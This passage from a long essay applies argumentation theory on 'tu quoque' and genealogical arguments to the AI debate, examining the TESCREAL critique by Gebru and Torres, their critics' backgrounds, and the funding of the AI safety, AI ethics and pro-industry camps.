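People can also contradict themselves in words. In *Attacking authority*, Matthews describes an Australian television interview with a marketing executive. The interviewer first let him boast about how effectively advertising changes people's behaviour, then asked near the end whether advertisers shared the blame for a rise in teenage smoking. The executive denied any real link. Viewers who had been relying on his expertise had good reason to stop until he explained the contradiction.

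The contradiction was easy to establish because both statements came in one interview. *More about Fallacies as Derailments of Strategic Maneuvering* (van Eemeren and Houtlosser, 2003) treats it as essential that both statements belong to the same discussion. In its model, participants agree in the opening stage of a discussion on what they will take for granted. Suppose one person proposes to assume that promises must always be kept. Another may refuse on the grounds that the first person has just defended breaking one. That reason is good only if the defense was part of the same discussion, because people can assume something for the sake of one discussion and the opposite in another.

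A newspaper article and a reader's letter a week later can belong to the same discussion, but only if they concern the same disagreement, follow the same rules of debate and share their other assumptions. The person accused of inconsistency must also have the same role in both, so a barrister can argue for the defence one week and for the prosecution the next without being open to that accusation.

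However, the test seems too lenient towards double standards. Suppose a critic dismisses AI safety because of its donors, then later praises a study of biased software that a foundation paid for. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser's conditions allow the critic to assume opposite things about donors because these are different disagreements, but applying one rule to opponents and another to friends is a double standard. The defender of AI safety can get round this by asking in the first discussion whether donors discredit research in general. The critic then has to defend the answer in that discussion.

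### If the roles were reversed

"You'd be singing a different tune if it were your money" is a "you too" about something that hasn't happened. Anderson, Aikin and colleagues (2011), in *Tu quoque arguments, subjunctive inconsistency, and questions of relevance*, call this the subjunctive version. They think it can be a good argument if the imagined change would improve the person's judgement. An opponent of the death penalty might support it if their own child were murdered, but this is a weak objection to their view because grief makes people poor judges of proportionate punishment. The reply is stronger against a Tennessee Titans fan who denies that the team plays dirty, because they might well see the fouls if they supported nobody. In a 1954 study, Dartmouth and Princeton supporters each interpreted the same football game in their own team's favour.

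In a commentary on Anderson and colleagues, the philosopher Christoph Lumer welcomed the subjunctive version as an addition to the theory but denied that any tu quoque is a good argument. In his view, pointing out an inconsistency is a legitimate request to remove it, but nothing more. Two conflicting claims can't both be true, but the conflict doesn't show which is false. He also didn't think it helps to add that people judge better in some circumstances than in others. To establish how often neutral spectators are right about fouls, you would first have to know which tackles were fouls. The fan can also deny that they would change their mind, and is better placed than the critic to know.

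Anderson and colleagues reply with an example from the *Odyssey*. If you say that Odysseus never gets home, I can answer that you would say otherwise if you read to the end. We all know that people who have finished a book are better judges of how it ends. Anderson and colleagues are right that we can sometimes tell who is better placed to judge before we settle the dispute, and Lumer's demand seems too strict for such cases.

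Someone who tells a critic of AI safety, "You'd object if someone dismissed AI ethics because of its donors," can be asking the critic to apply the rule to both fields or explain the difference, which Lumer considers a legitimate request. People in the AI debate rarely need the more ambitious claim that the critic would judge AI more accurately after changing places with a safety researcher.

### When the charge is about origins

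This request has a particular force when the original charge is itself about someone's origins or interests. Suppose a critic says that nobody should trust AI safety research because billionaires pay for it, and a defender answers that billionaires pay for the critic's research too. The exchange looks like this:

1. Research that billionaires pay for is untrustworthy.
2. Billionaires pay for AI safety research.
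3. So AI safety research is untrustworthy.
4. Billionaires also pay for the critic's research.
5. The critic trusts that research.

Lines 1 to 3 are the charge, and lines 4 and 5 are the reply. If line 1 is true, line 4 implies that the critic's research is untrustworthy. The critic can stop trusting it, give up line 1, or replace line 1 with a narrower rule that treats the two fields differently. For example, the rule might apply only to research whose donors choose the questions, if the critic's donors don't. The reply shows that the critic must do one of these things, but it doesn't show which.

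The critic made funding relevant by relying on line 1, so the textbook objection to "you too", that the accuser's own situation is irrelevant, fails here. The objection would succeed if "you too" were a reply to a complaint that relies on no rule about money, such as Gebru's complaint about the model that praised eating glass. According to Matthews, the Victorian logician Augustus De Morgan made a similar exception, accepting a charge of inconsistency as a "valid defence" when the original argument was a personal attack.

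But no combination of the five lines implies that AI could wipe out humanity, because none of them is about what AI can do. Matthews also quotes Richard Whately, an older contemporary of De Morgan, who held that an argument of this kind shows only that "this man is bound to admit it", given his own principles or conduct, so someone with different principles needn't accept the conclusion.

The reply can also bring out a reason that the critic hasn't stated. In an example from axelbarcelo's *The Paris Attacks ... tu quoque?* (2015), a professor wants to have John and Mary to dinner because they have just graduated. A colleague points out that Ezekiel has just graduated too, but the professor hasn't included him. This suggests that the professor has some further reason for choosing John and Mary, though it doesn't show that they shouldn't be invited. Similarly, a critic who objects to only one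 camp's donors may have another, perhaps much better, reason for distrusting that camp, and can now state it.

Some critics already apply the rule to themselves. When she launched DAIR, Gebru explained to The Washington Post how even an independent institute can depend on its donors: "Let's say I antagonize a funder." Pointing out that she also has donors is therefore a weak reply. A defender of AI safety would have to show that Gebru judges her own donors' influence more leniently than that of effective altruists.

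Courts also have to separate good uses of "you too" from bad ones. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser cite a 1999 decision in which the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled that an accused person can't plead that the enemy committed crimes too, because the laws of war bind each side whatever the other does. The judges would still hear about events elsewhere if this helped to rebut the allegations or explain what the accused had done, but the defence had to state its purpose first. Requiring people to state their purpose would be useful in arguments about AI too.

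### Whether rationalists have a faith too

Religious believers have long had a "you too" reply to rationalists, who say that people should accept only what argument or experience supports. That principle is hard to support without going in a circle, because anyone who argues for it is already relying on argument. Popper conceded this in 1945 and said that his own view rested on "an irrational faith in reason". *Pancritical Rationalism Re Examined* (Cíntora, 2024) recounts how his student William Bartley saw that opponents could use this concession. They could argue that if everyone has to make some irrational commitment, a Christian may make whichever one they please, and nobody has the right to criticise it.

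Bartley tried to block this reply by proposing that rationalists hold all their positions open to criticism, including rationalism itself, so that they need no faith in anything. Cíntora thinks a recent version of this idea is too permissive, because someone who takes the Book of Genesis literally could listen to every objection from geology, invent an excuse for each, and still count as rational.

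Joseph Agassi, another of Popper's students, questioned whether anyone has to choose between reason and faith. In "Rationality and the Tu Quoque Argument" (1973), he argued that anyone able to consider the choice has already gone beyond it. The believer assumes that only a lifelong commitment counts, but Agassi saw rationality as a willingness to experiment with ideas, which requires no such commitment. In *Critical Rationalism, Comprehensive or Qualified* (2012), he calls rationalism a working hypothesis. He doesn't claim to have proved it, and he accepts the ancient sceptics' argument that such proofs are impossible.

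Agassi also explains what is wrong with the believer's reply. We all leave some assumptions unexamined at times because we can't examine everything at once, but the believer treats this as permission to protect one particular assumption for good. This diagnosis is convincing even to people who aren't satisfied with calling rationalism a hypothesis.

People in the AI debate make the same mistake when they argue that, because everyone is biased, their opponents can't criticise their bias. An AI ethicist may never have asked why their field doubts that machines could take over, and a safety researcher may never have asked why their own field expects it. Both can admit this and start asking, and the other's past neglect does not excuse either of them for refusing.

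### Five replies from the AI debate

In May 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google and could now speak freely about the dangers of AI. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent figure in AI ethics who runs the messaging service Signal, described this to Fast Company as an "autumn-years redemption tour". She complained that Hinton hadn't supported Gebru and others when they took risks to oppose Google. This charge of hypocrisy is rather weak by Aikin's standards, because Google had forced Gebru out more than two years earlier over different concerns, and Hinton said he had only recently come to think that machines might soon be more intelligent than people. Even a stronger charge would have been evidence only about Hinton's courage or sincerity, not about what machines will do.

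Brennan accuses Torres of **unequal standards** by replying that every social movement seeks money and influence, as longtermists do. The accusation is fair if Torres would accept the same behaviour from, say, climate campaigners. Torres could answer by pointing to a difference, such as how much money longtermists have or what they want governments to do. That would improve the argument by making it about longtermists' wealth and aims.

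Adelstein's reductio about Rawls and eugenics targets a false rule. It would work equally well whether or not Gebru and Torres had donors or embarrassing ancestors of their own, which makes it the most useful of the five replies. If it succeeds, critics lose the argument from pedigree but keep any other arguments they have against AI safety.

The industry optimist Marc Andreessen wrote in "Why AI Will Save the World" (2023) that AI safety experts and AI ethicists "are paid to be doomers". Many people suspect that investors play down AI's dangers because they profit from it, and Andreessen makes a similar accusation against people who warn about those dangers. At best, his remark would establish the **equal unreliability** of both sides. Skeptic Ink's *non fallacious uses of tu quoque* (2014) describes a similar case, in which a reader of the left-wing Daily Mirror complains that the Daily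 Mail is biased towards the right. Replying that the Mirror is biased too doesn't refute the complaint, since both papers may be biased. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, so if pay makes people unreliable, readers have a reason to discount his optimism too. He also hasn't shown that the two sides are equally unreliable, which would require evidence that a researcher's salary sways opinions as much as an investor's stake does.

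David Sacks's phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" echoes "military-industrial complex" and so applies to AI's opponents a suspicion more often directed at industry. If someone had accused AI companies of buying influence, he could have used the phrase to ask whether the accuser objected as much to influence bought by others. But Sacks was explaining why the public distrusts AI, and the phrase does nothing to rebut the public's own complaints. A parent who worries that a chatbot is doing their child's homework hasn't appealed to any rule about money, so they can't be accused of applying one inconsistently. The child might still be cheating even if a billionaire had paid for the advertisement that first made the parent suspicious.

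## The intellectual and personal histories behind the TESCREAL critique

Some people have responded to Gebru and Torres's history of AI safety by tracing the pair's own ideas to religious quarrels in early modern Europe. Others point out that Torres once belonged to the movement they now attack and that Gebru left Google after a bitter dispute.

### From the Jesuits to the critics of Silicon Valley

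*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* introduces a longer essay by the same author, *The Great Idolatry*, which gives the critics of TESCREAL their own acronym, R9PRESENTATIONALISM. It stands for 23 qualities, nine of which begin with P. The qualities include "relational", "participatory", "embodied" and "localist". The author thinks people with these qualities share a theology, often without knowing it, in which the pursuit of a technological paradise is a form of idolatry.

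The story begins with the Calvinists, who taught that God had decided in advance whom to save, and the Jansenists, Catholics with similar views. The Jesuits opposed both, and so, later, did royalist Anglicans who followed Archbishop Laud. They defended free will, and held that people reach God through ritual, beauty and the institutions of the church. They also warned that zealots who trusted only in a text would be worse tyrants than any king. According to the essay, their argument reached today's left in five steps:

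1. After the French Revolution, conservatives such as Edmund Burke used it against the Enlightenment, which they saw as a continuation of Calvinism. The attack on predestination became an attack on determinism.
2. In the nineteenth century, landowners who disliked both capitalism and socialism kept it alive, mostly through the arts.
3. By the early twentieth century, writers and scholars had adopted it to defend the humanities against the new sciences of human behaviour.
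4. After 1945, it appealed to people who rejected capitalism, communism and fascism alike and were afraid of the atomic bomb.
5. From the 1960s, activists made it part of left-wing politics, as a defence of marginalised people against a cruel and calculating modernity.

Another argument in the essay doesn't depend on this history. Torres and others call TESCREAL a secular religion, and the author asks, "so what?" Few of the people who make this accusation are militant atheists. Many are religious themselves, or complain that technologists leave too little room for the spiritual traditions of minorities. They would object if someone dismissed any other belief system merely for being religious, so they need to explain what is wrong with this religion in particular.

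Torres can meet that demand. They told the Truthdig audience that they left longtermism partly because they had read about utopian movements that became violent. People who expect a paradise and think good ends justify the means will find it hard to rule anything out. This complaint is about what certain believers might do, and it would apply equally to a political party that nobody would call a religion.

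"So what?" is also a good answer to the essay itself. Jesuit intellectual ancestors don't discredit critics of the hope for a technological paradise any more than religious ancestors discredit that hope. The author, who identifies as left-wing and progressive, wants to show that Gebru and Torres get their ideas mainly from reactionaries. That might embarrass them, but it is no better an argument against their criticism than descent from Galton is against AI safety.

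### How the two histories compare

When the author posted a summary online, one reader asked whether it was satire, a deliberately absurd framework to match TESCREAL. The author replied seriously. Another reader was fascinated but asked how to check the history, and the author conceded that they should cite more sources. In the essay, the author writes "I am not an expert" and says they are writing the series partly to learn about the subject.

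*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* would have worked better as satire. It follows the five grounds of the TESCREAL paper closely, and even hints at a shared prejudice by noting that critics who praise humaneness like to call their opponents "soulless" and "ghouls". If a self-described non-expert can write a matching genealogy for the other side, such genealogies must be fairly easy to produce and should impress readers less. They are also easy to extend. A sympathetic reader commented that people in Italy often trace the same mindset to the philosopher Benedetto Croce.

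*The Great Idolatry* is a good deal weaker as history than the Gebru and Torres paper it criticizes. Gebru and Torres cover about a century and a half and quote the people they write about. The essay covers more than four hundred years, but its notes are mostly links to recent articles and podcasts, and the only old text among them is Burke's book on the French Revolution.

The essay also has nothing like the TESCREAL paper's best evidence, which is that the same people belong to several of the movements the paper groups together. Nick Bostrom, for example, helped to organise the transhumanist movement, so its influence on him is clear. The essay names more than two dozen thinkers, including Martin Heidegger, who held that we can live authentically only by facing our own death. But it doesn't show that Gebru or Torres learned anything from them.

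Gebru and Torres sometimes have to guess as well. In *TESCREALism*, an interview with Sirius (2023), Torres discussed how many people in Silicon Valley's boardrooms accept the whole bundle of ideas. Torres said that a lot of these people wouldn't even use the word "transhumanism", but expressed a "strong suspicion" that such ideas are "the water that these people swim in". The essay makes a similar claim about critics of technology and theology. Both claims are hard to test, because people can fit the theory without having heard of the ideas that supposedly influenced them. Torres's claim is easier to check, since someone could ask a sample of executives whether they want to settle space or merge their brains with AI.

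A long list of qualities can also produce many matches by chance. Suppose that each of the 23 qualities applies to three in ten scholars in the humanities. The average scholar would then have about seven of them, so finding seven in Gebru's or Torres's work would show very little. Some of the qualities seem to fit. Gebru told the Truthdig audience that effective altruism bothered her from the start because it was "making things abstract" instead of connecting with the people around you. Torres told Midlane that leaving the movement had given them a new "connectedness with life on this planet". But people have long preferred their neighbours to abstractions, and they can do so without any Jesuit influence.

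Torres also has a much closer religious influence. In *Émile Torres on Transhumanism, Longtermism and Existential Risks*, Danaylov (2023) lists the subjects of a two-hour conversation, including Torres's Baptist upbringing and the Rapture, the belief that Christ will carry the faithful up to heaven. Someone raised with such ideas might easily notice a resemblance between the end times and the singularity. The Baptists came out of English Puritanism, so on the essay's account Torres grew up on the side that the Jesuits and the royalist Anglicans opposed.

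### Torres as insider and as convert

Torres has changed their mind about transhumanism twice. They told Sirius that they came across it in the mid-2000s and that their second published paper was a critique of it. They later became "a sort of transhumanist", mainly because they thought the technology was inevitable and that it was better to join the people trying to steer it.

Torres went on to have a substantial career in the field. According to Danaylov, they wrote for the Future of Life Institute, were an affiliate scholar at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and gave a talk at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Their 2017 book, *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing*, was an introduction to existential risks with a foreword by the astronomer Martin Rees. Torres also worked as a research assistant to Ray Kurzweil, the best-known proponent of the singularity, on *The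 Singularity Is Nearer*. In 2019 they spent several months at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and they told Midlane that they left thinking, "Something's not right here." They first criticised longtermism publicly at the end of that year.

A sympathetic reader will see Torres as an insider. Torres can report what members of the movement said to each other in private, which Gebru and most other critics can't. But insiders can also miss a great deal. Torres, speaking to the Truthdig audience, said they had perhaps been "a bit oblivious" to the racism and other prejudices they now find throughout the community. The evidence for those prejudices therefore comes mostly from a later search through people's writings, which an outsider could have done.

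Torres's account can be checked against the memories of R. U. Sirius, an insider with different sympathies who edited the transhumanist magazine *h+* from about 2007 to 2010. Sirius told Torres that people in that world mostly talked about living longer, and that the idea of sacrificing present people for imaginary future ones "did not seem to be much in circulation". Torres said this sounded right, adding that people in the community realised only in the 2000s how large the future could be and changed their moral priorities as a result. Torres had described the TESCREAL bundle to Truthdig's audience as a fairly cohesive whole stretching from the late 1980s to the present. The exchange with Sirius suggests that one of the parts Torres finds most dangerous was a later addition.

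A less sympathetic reader will see a former believer with a grudge. Brennan calls TESCREALism "a personal issue for Torres". When Midlane asked why they had started a podcast on the subject, Torres replied, "To destroy the TESCREAL movement!" and then admitted that this was a bit too grandiose. People who have left a movement often want to show they were right to leave, and much of Torres's reputation depends on the movement being dangerous.

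However, Torres gives intellectual reasons for leaving, not complaints about how anyone treated them. They read more widely, learned about violent utopias, and studied population ethics, the branch of philosophy that asks whether it is good to create more happy people. They concluded that the arguments behind longtermism were weaker than they had hoped. Torres doesn't seem to have turned against altruism. Danaylov reports that they have pledged to give away everything they earn above $35,000 a year, which is more than most effective altruists promise.

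Criticising a movement from inside can also harm the critic. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two researchers who worked on existential risk, wrote a paper criticising the field's methods. *Democratising Risk*, a post about what happened next, describes losing sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors. Some of the arguments that followed were about whether effective altruist funders would stop supporting the two researchers and their institutions. If Torres faced similar pressures in 2019, their first public criticism went against their own interests, which makes it more likely to have been sincere. After they became known as a critic, however, their interests favoured standing by the criticism.

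Torres can be sincere and still be wrong about AI, and their years in the movement don't make them an authority on it. Their reasons for leaving concerned ethics. When Sirius brought up the timing of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in October 2023, Torres said that the subject was "just not my area of expertise" and that they saw no obvious path from systems like ChatGPT to AGI. AI has improved enormously since then, so readers need newer evidence, whether they see Torres as a whistleblower or a disgruntled former member.

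### Gebru, Google and the foundations

Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020. She and several colleagues had written a paper on the dangers of large language models, and Google told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, said the paper ignored too much relevant research. Gebru set conditions for complying and wrote that if Google couldn't meet them, she would work out a date to leave. Google refused, ended her employment immediately, and said it had accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her. They disagree mainly about whether offering to leave at a later date amounts to resigning.

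Gebru's own account of the timing makes it doubtful that Google's treatment of her or her current foundation funding explains her attacks on the AI industry, or at least her hostility to effective altruism. She told the Truthdig audience in 2023 that she had first heard of the movement more than ten years earlier and had disliked it "from the get-go". Soon afterwards an acquaintance told her about an effective altruist conference at which Peter Thiel had urged people to work on AI. When OpenAI launched in 2015, she was so angry that she wrote a letter about it just for herself. Later events may have coloured these memories, but if they are roughly accurate, she distrusted these people years before she quarrelled with Google or founded DAIR.

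Gebru's opponents can use the same memories. She disliked effective altruism as soon as someone described it to her, and she didn't know what cosmism was until she was working on the paper with Torres. The links to eugenics that she found during that work therefore can't have first turned her against the movement. They may have confirmed an opinion she already held, which is a good reason to check whether she and Torres overlooked contrary evidence, but not a reason to think the links are imaginary.

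She also has a professional interest in the dispute, which she acknowledges. As companies with effective altruist money came to dominate AI, she felt they were "preventing me from doing my job". AI ethics and AI safety compete for grants, staff and politicians' attention, so each stands to gain if the other loses credibility.

Gebru launched DAIR on the first anniversary of her departure from Google, with $3.7 million from foundations. In its announcement, DAIR promised research free from "Big Tech's pervasive influence". The move did give her more independence. The Ford Foundation, one of DAIR's funders, has no language model to protect, while Google could obstruct a paper about a technology it was developing.

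The foundations that funded DAIR had their own views on AI. The head of the Kapor Center, whose money comes from the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, said in the announcement that scholars like Gebru had shown how algorithms can be "riddled with bias". The president of the Ford Foundation praised her for prioritising "the voices of impacted communities". According to the announcement, the funders had long supported people in the field, including Gebru, so their relationship with her predated DAIR.

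A donor who expects to hear about bias might hesitate to renew a grant to researchers who keep failing to find any. That is a reasonable worry about DAIR's research as a whole, but it has less bearing on the TESCREAL paper. DAIR presents the paper as its own work, but nobody has produced evidence that a foundation asked for it or influenced its conclusions. As with AI safety's grants, the donors may have chosen someone who already agreed with them. Gebru's defenders can't accept that explanation for only one side unless they can show that the donors behave differently.

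### The counter-critics

Brennan published their criticism of Torres in Asterisk, a magazine that says it is supported by donors, subscriptions and a grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest effective altruist grant-maker. Open Philanthropy recommended $730,000 to launch the magazine. Its *Effective Ventures Foundation USA — Asterisk* (2023) records a further $937,231, and its *Obelus — Asterisk* (2024) another $1,134,769. The three grants total $2,802,000, about three-quarters of DAIR's initial funding. The first two came under a programme to build the community of people working on global catastrophic risks, largely the same community that Torres attacks.

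Asterisk says it has full editorial independence and discloses its relationship with any funder mentioned in a story. Brennan mentions Open Philanthropy as an example of a funder that helps both present and future people, but there is no disclosure in the article or its notes that Open Philanthropy supports the magazine. Asterisk may have adopted its policy later. Even so, readers who learned from the article that Torres had a personal stake in the subject would have liked to know about the magazine's stake too.

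James Hughes, who defended futurism in an essay with Eli Sennesh, directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which he founded with Bostrom in 2004. Torres was once an affiliate scholar there. Hughes and Sennesh published their essay on the institute's blog. Hughes therefore has a reputation to protect. Torres has acknowledged Hughes as a democratic socialist but told Sirius that Hughes's influence was minor compared with Bostrom's. Hughes, Bostrom and Torres all had ties to this small institute but disagree about nearly everything in this dispute, so their affiliation would have been a poor predictor of their opinions.

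Some counter-critics disclose their interests. *Remarks about longtermism*, a reply to one of Torres's articles, discloses that its author worked at Bostrom's institute, because Torres had mentioned it. Torres had written that it was difficult to overstate longtermism's influence. The reply says that it is quite easy, for example by claiming that most people have changed their lives because of longtermism. An employee of the institute might well prefer people to think longtermism less powerful than Torres suggests. But readers can see for themselves that the example is an overstatement, and that the reply takes a figure of speech rather literally.

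### Where the regress stops helping

Suppose a reader learns from Brennan that Torres has a personal stake in attacking TESCREAL. Then someone points out who funds Brennan's magazine. That person works for an institute with its own donors, and the colleague who reveals this once had a fellowship from an effective altruist charity. This could continue indefinitely, with each step revealing something about another speaker. But after the first one or two steps, the reader learns nothing more about TESCREAL, and they never learn anything about whether AI is dangerous.

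The early steps are useful because they show which statements need a second source. Readers can judge Brennan's argument that all social movements raise money and seek influence from what they already know, whoever paid for the magazine, but most have to take Brennan's word that effective altruists universally condemned Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud. Similarly, anyone can examine Torres's argument that utopian ends may justify terrible means, but Torres's description of how people in the movement talk and live depends on Torres's honesty and memory. For example, Torres told Midlane that just about everybody they knew in the community wore tags asking for their body to be frozen after death.

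These claims don't require anyone to settle whose background is worse:

| Claim | Who makes it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists universally condemned Bankman-Fried's fraud | Brennan | Read what they wrote when his company collapsed in November 2022 |
| Nearly everyone Torres knew in the movement had arranged to be frozen | Torres, to Midlane | Ask a sample of members, or compare membership figures from the companies that do the freezing |
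| Transhumanists seldom discussed sacrificing present people for future ones before 2010 | Sirius | Search the magazines and mailing lists of the period |

A check can have a history too. If an effective altruist group ran the survey about freezing, Torres might reasonably ask how it chose the sample, because the answer could change the result. Whether the statistician once had a Ford Foundation grant matters only if the grant could have affected the sample, the questions or the counting. If Torres and Brennan can both inspect those and find nothing wrong, they no longer need to consider the statistician's biography.

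## Money and interests on every side of the AI debate

Every camp in the AI debate needs money, and money is easier to trace than intellectual ancestry. For each camp, it matters who pays, how much they pay, what they would gain if the camp got its way, and how much of this outsiders can find out.

### The donors to AI safety

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest donor to AI safety. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. David Sacks accused effective altruist billionaires of spending about as much altogether as Coefficient Giving expects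 to commit in 2026.

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. It also gave the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman $10 million towards an institute, approving the grant 12 days after the first conversation. A typical grant now needs the agreement of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

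The hurry comes from a belief that AI powerful enough to transform the world may arrive within a few years. Anyone can check some of the reasons Coefficient Giving offers for this belief, such as AI's rapid progress at writing software.

Coefficient Giving's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. The grant-maker mentions that investigation when it describes Redwood's work. A genealogical critic could suspect that donors reward alarming findings. To support that suspicion, the critic would need to know how the donors treat researchers who look for dangerous behaviour but don't find it.

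Moskovitz and Tuna are giving their money away, so they don't profit from a slower AI industry the way an investor profits from a faster one. But Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another large donor to AI safety research, both invested in the AI developer Anthropic in 2021, soon after it was founded.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's leaders warn that AI could cause a catastrophe, and the company makes its money by selling AI. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, and in July Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million. The company says the group can't use either gift to influence an election. But if Anthropic pays for the group's policy work, the group may be able to spend more of its other donors' money on candidates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also given $1 million to the Public First network of political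 committees, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given only the first $20 million by then. American law doesn't require nonprofits of this kind to name their donors, so outsiders can't identify everyone who gave the rest.

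A company can want regulation for selfish reasons. If a law makes every developer write safety reports, a large company can afford the staff and a start-up may not be able to. California's SB 53, an AI transparency law that Anthropic endorsed in 2025, doesn't fit this explanation well, because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law might still help Anthropic, because the company already published much of what the law requires and rivals that didn't would have more to change. Either sincere concern or commercial advantage could lead Anthropic to support such a law, so its support alone can't show which mattered more.

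### The foundations behind AI ethics

In October 2025 ten American foundations announced Humanity AI, a commitment of $500 million over five years. The ten include the MacArthur, Ford and Mozilla foundations and the Omidyar Network. MacArthur lists its priorities as democracy, education, the humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security.

Spread evenly, the $500 million commitment comes to $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. The comparison is rough because some of the $500 million will go to journalism, schools and the arts, and the figure leaves out what universities, governments and companies spend on AI ethics. A gap this large is new, since Coefficient Giving's total in 2024 was less than $200 million.

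The first grants from Humanity AI's shared fund followed in May 2026. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten organisations that received $500,000 each, including the AI Now Institute and DAIR. Another $3 million will fund a project that hosts public library discussions about how communities could direct the use of AI. The whole package, including $10 million for a later round of applications, is about a ninth the size of the grant to Resolution.

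Much of these donors' money came from technology. Pierre Omidyar founded eBay, Mitch Kapor founded the software company Lotus, and David Siegel co-founded Two Sigma, a hedge fund that relies heavily on computer models. The Ford Foundation has a $16 billion endowment, which almost certainly includes shares in technology companies. It would probably get slightly richer if the AI industry did well, so a financial motive would favor praising the industry over funding its critics. The foundations also have other interests, such as their reputations and their long-standing commitment to causes like workers' rights.

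### Industry money in AI ethics

People in AI ethics worry more about money from technology companies than about money from foundations. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares these companies with the tobacco industry. Its title alludes to Project Whitecoat, Philip Morris's secret effort to recruit sympathetic scientists.

Abdalla and Abdalla searched for financial ties between 14 large technology companies and computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Forty-nine of the professors had published at least one paper on AI ethics or fairness since 2015, and 33 of those 49 gave enough information about their funding. Nineteen of the 33, or 58%, had received a grant or award directly from one of the companies. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted graduate funding and past jobs, including internships, 32 of the 33, or 97%, had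 financial ties to the companies.

Funding is unknown for 16 of the professors, so the share who had received direct funding could be anywhere from 39% to 71%. In the 97% figure, a summer internship many years ago counts the same as a large current grant. Among all the professors at these universities who worked on AI and whose funding is known, 48 of 83 had received it directly from the companies. That is also 58%, so the ethicists were no more likely than their colleagues to have received direct industry funding. The sample also omits the philosophers, sociologists and activists who do much of the field's most critical work.

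Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that the companies set out to influence anyone. We know what tobacco executives intended because lawsuits exposed their internal documents. The industry's research council, whose lawyers often chose the projects, refused to fund proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive, but paid for research into whether keeping pet birds caused lung cancer. Even if every scientist involved had been honest, the published research would still have given readers the wrong impression. Abdalla and Abdalla think something similar could happen in AI without any plan, because researchers who need grants will propose what companies like. They counted the researchers who had these ties but didn't test whether the money changed anyone's conclusions.

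Rodrigo Ochigame makes a stronger accusation in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019). Ochigame had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in the AI ethics group of Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. A government can leave a technology unregulated, require technical adjustments that hardly affect profits, or restrict or even ban it. Companies prefer the first two options. According to Ochigame, they promoted "ethical AI" because research on making facial recognition fair suggests that the technology needs adjusting, when the better answer may be to forbid the police to use it.

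The best evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, which five technology companies founded in 2016. In 2018 it drafted a statement on a California law that would expand the use of software to predict which defendants were safe to release before trial. The draft set out requirements for using such software responsibly, but Ochigame and three colleagues thought courts shouldn't use it at all. Ito privately complained that the Partnership watered down his group's message. Ito also directed money from a $27 million fund that helped create a leading AI ethics conference, now called FAccT. Most of the fund's money came from Omidyar and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. The article mentions that Omidyar also funds The Intercept.

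This is good evidence about the Partnership on AI, but Ochigame goes too far in calling AI ethics "a field conjured by a corporate lobby". Gebru was working at Microsoft when she and Joy Buolamwini reported the results of "Gender Shades", which criticized three products, including one of Microsoft's. The Partnership was among the ten groups that received $500,000 from Humanity AI in 2026. Critics will see a corporate body that now has the foundations' approval too, though defenders can say that foundation money will make it less dependent on companies.

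*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) examines a paper reporting an audit of Pymetrics, a company that sells software for screening job applicants. Pymetrics paid researchers at Northeastern University to audit the software and limited what they could examine. Four of the audit paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive. The audit found that the software met a legal standard of fairness, and the company then advertised it as "independently audited". The audit paper disclosed all these ties, but a customer who saw only the advertisement wouldn't have known about them.

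### The optimists' investments and Leading the Future

The optimists have the most direct financial interest. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz's venture capital firm owns shares in AI companies, and those shares will be worth more if AI spreads quickly and few laws slow it down.

Since August 2025, some of the optimists have also been paying for election campaigns through a network called Leading the Future. It consists mainly of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections but must name their donors. The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

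A few donors gave nearly all the money that Leading the Future's main committee has disclosed. NOTUS reported that the committee raised $50.3 million in 2025, including $12.5 million each from Andreessen, Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna. A filing by Leading the Future (2026) shows another $25 million in the first three months of 2026. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that all of that came from Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm.

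The network's total is less certain. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker of official filings, puts it at $80.8 million, but seems to double-count $5 million that the main committee passed to an affiliate. In April, the network claimed more than $140 million. Part of the difference may be money for its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors, and part may be money promised but not yet given. Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

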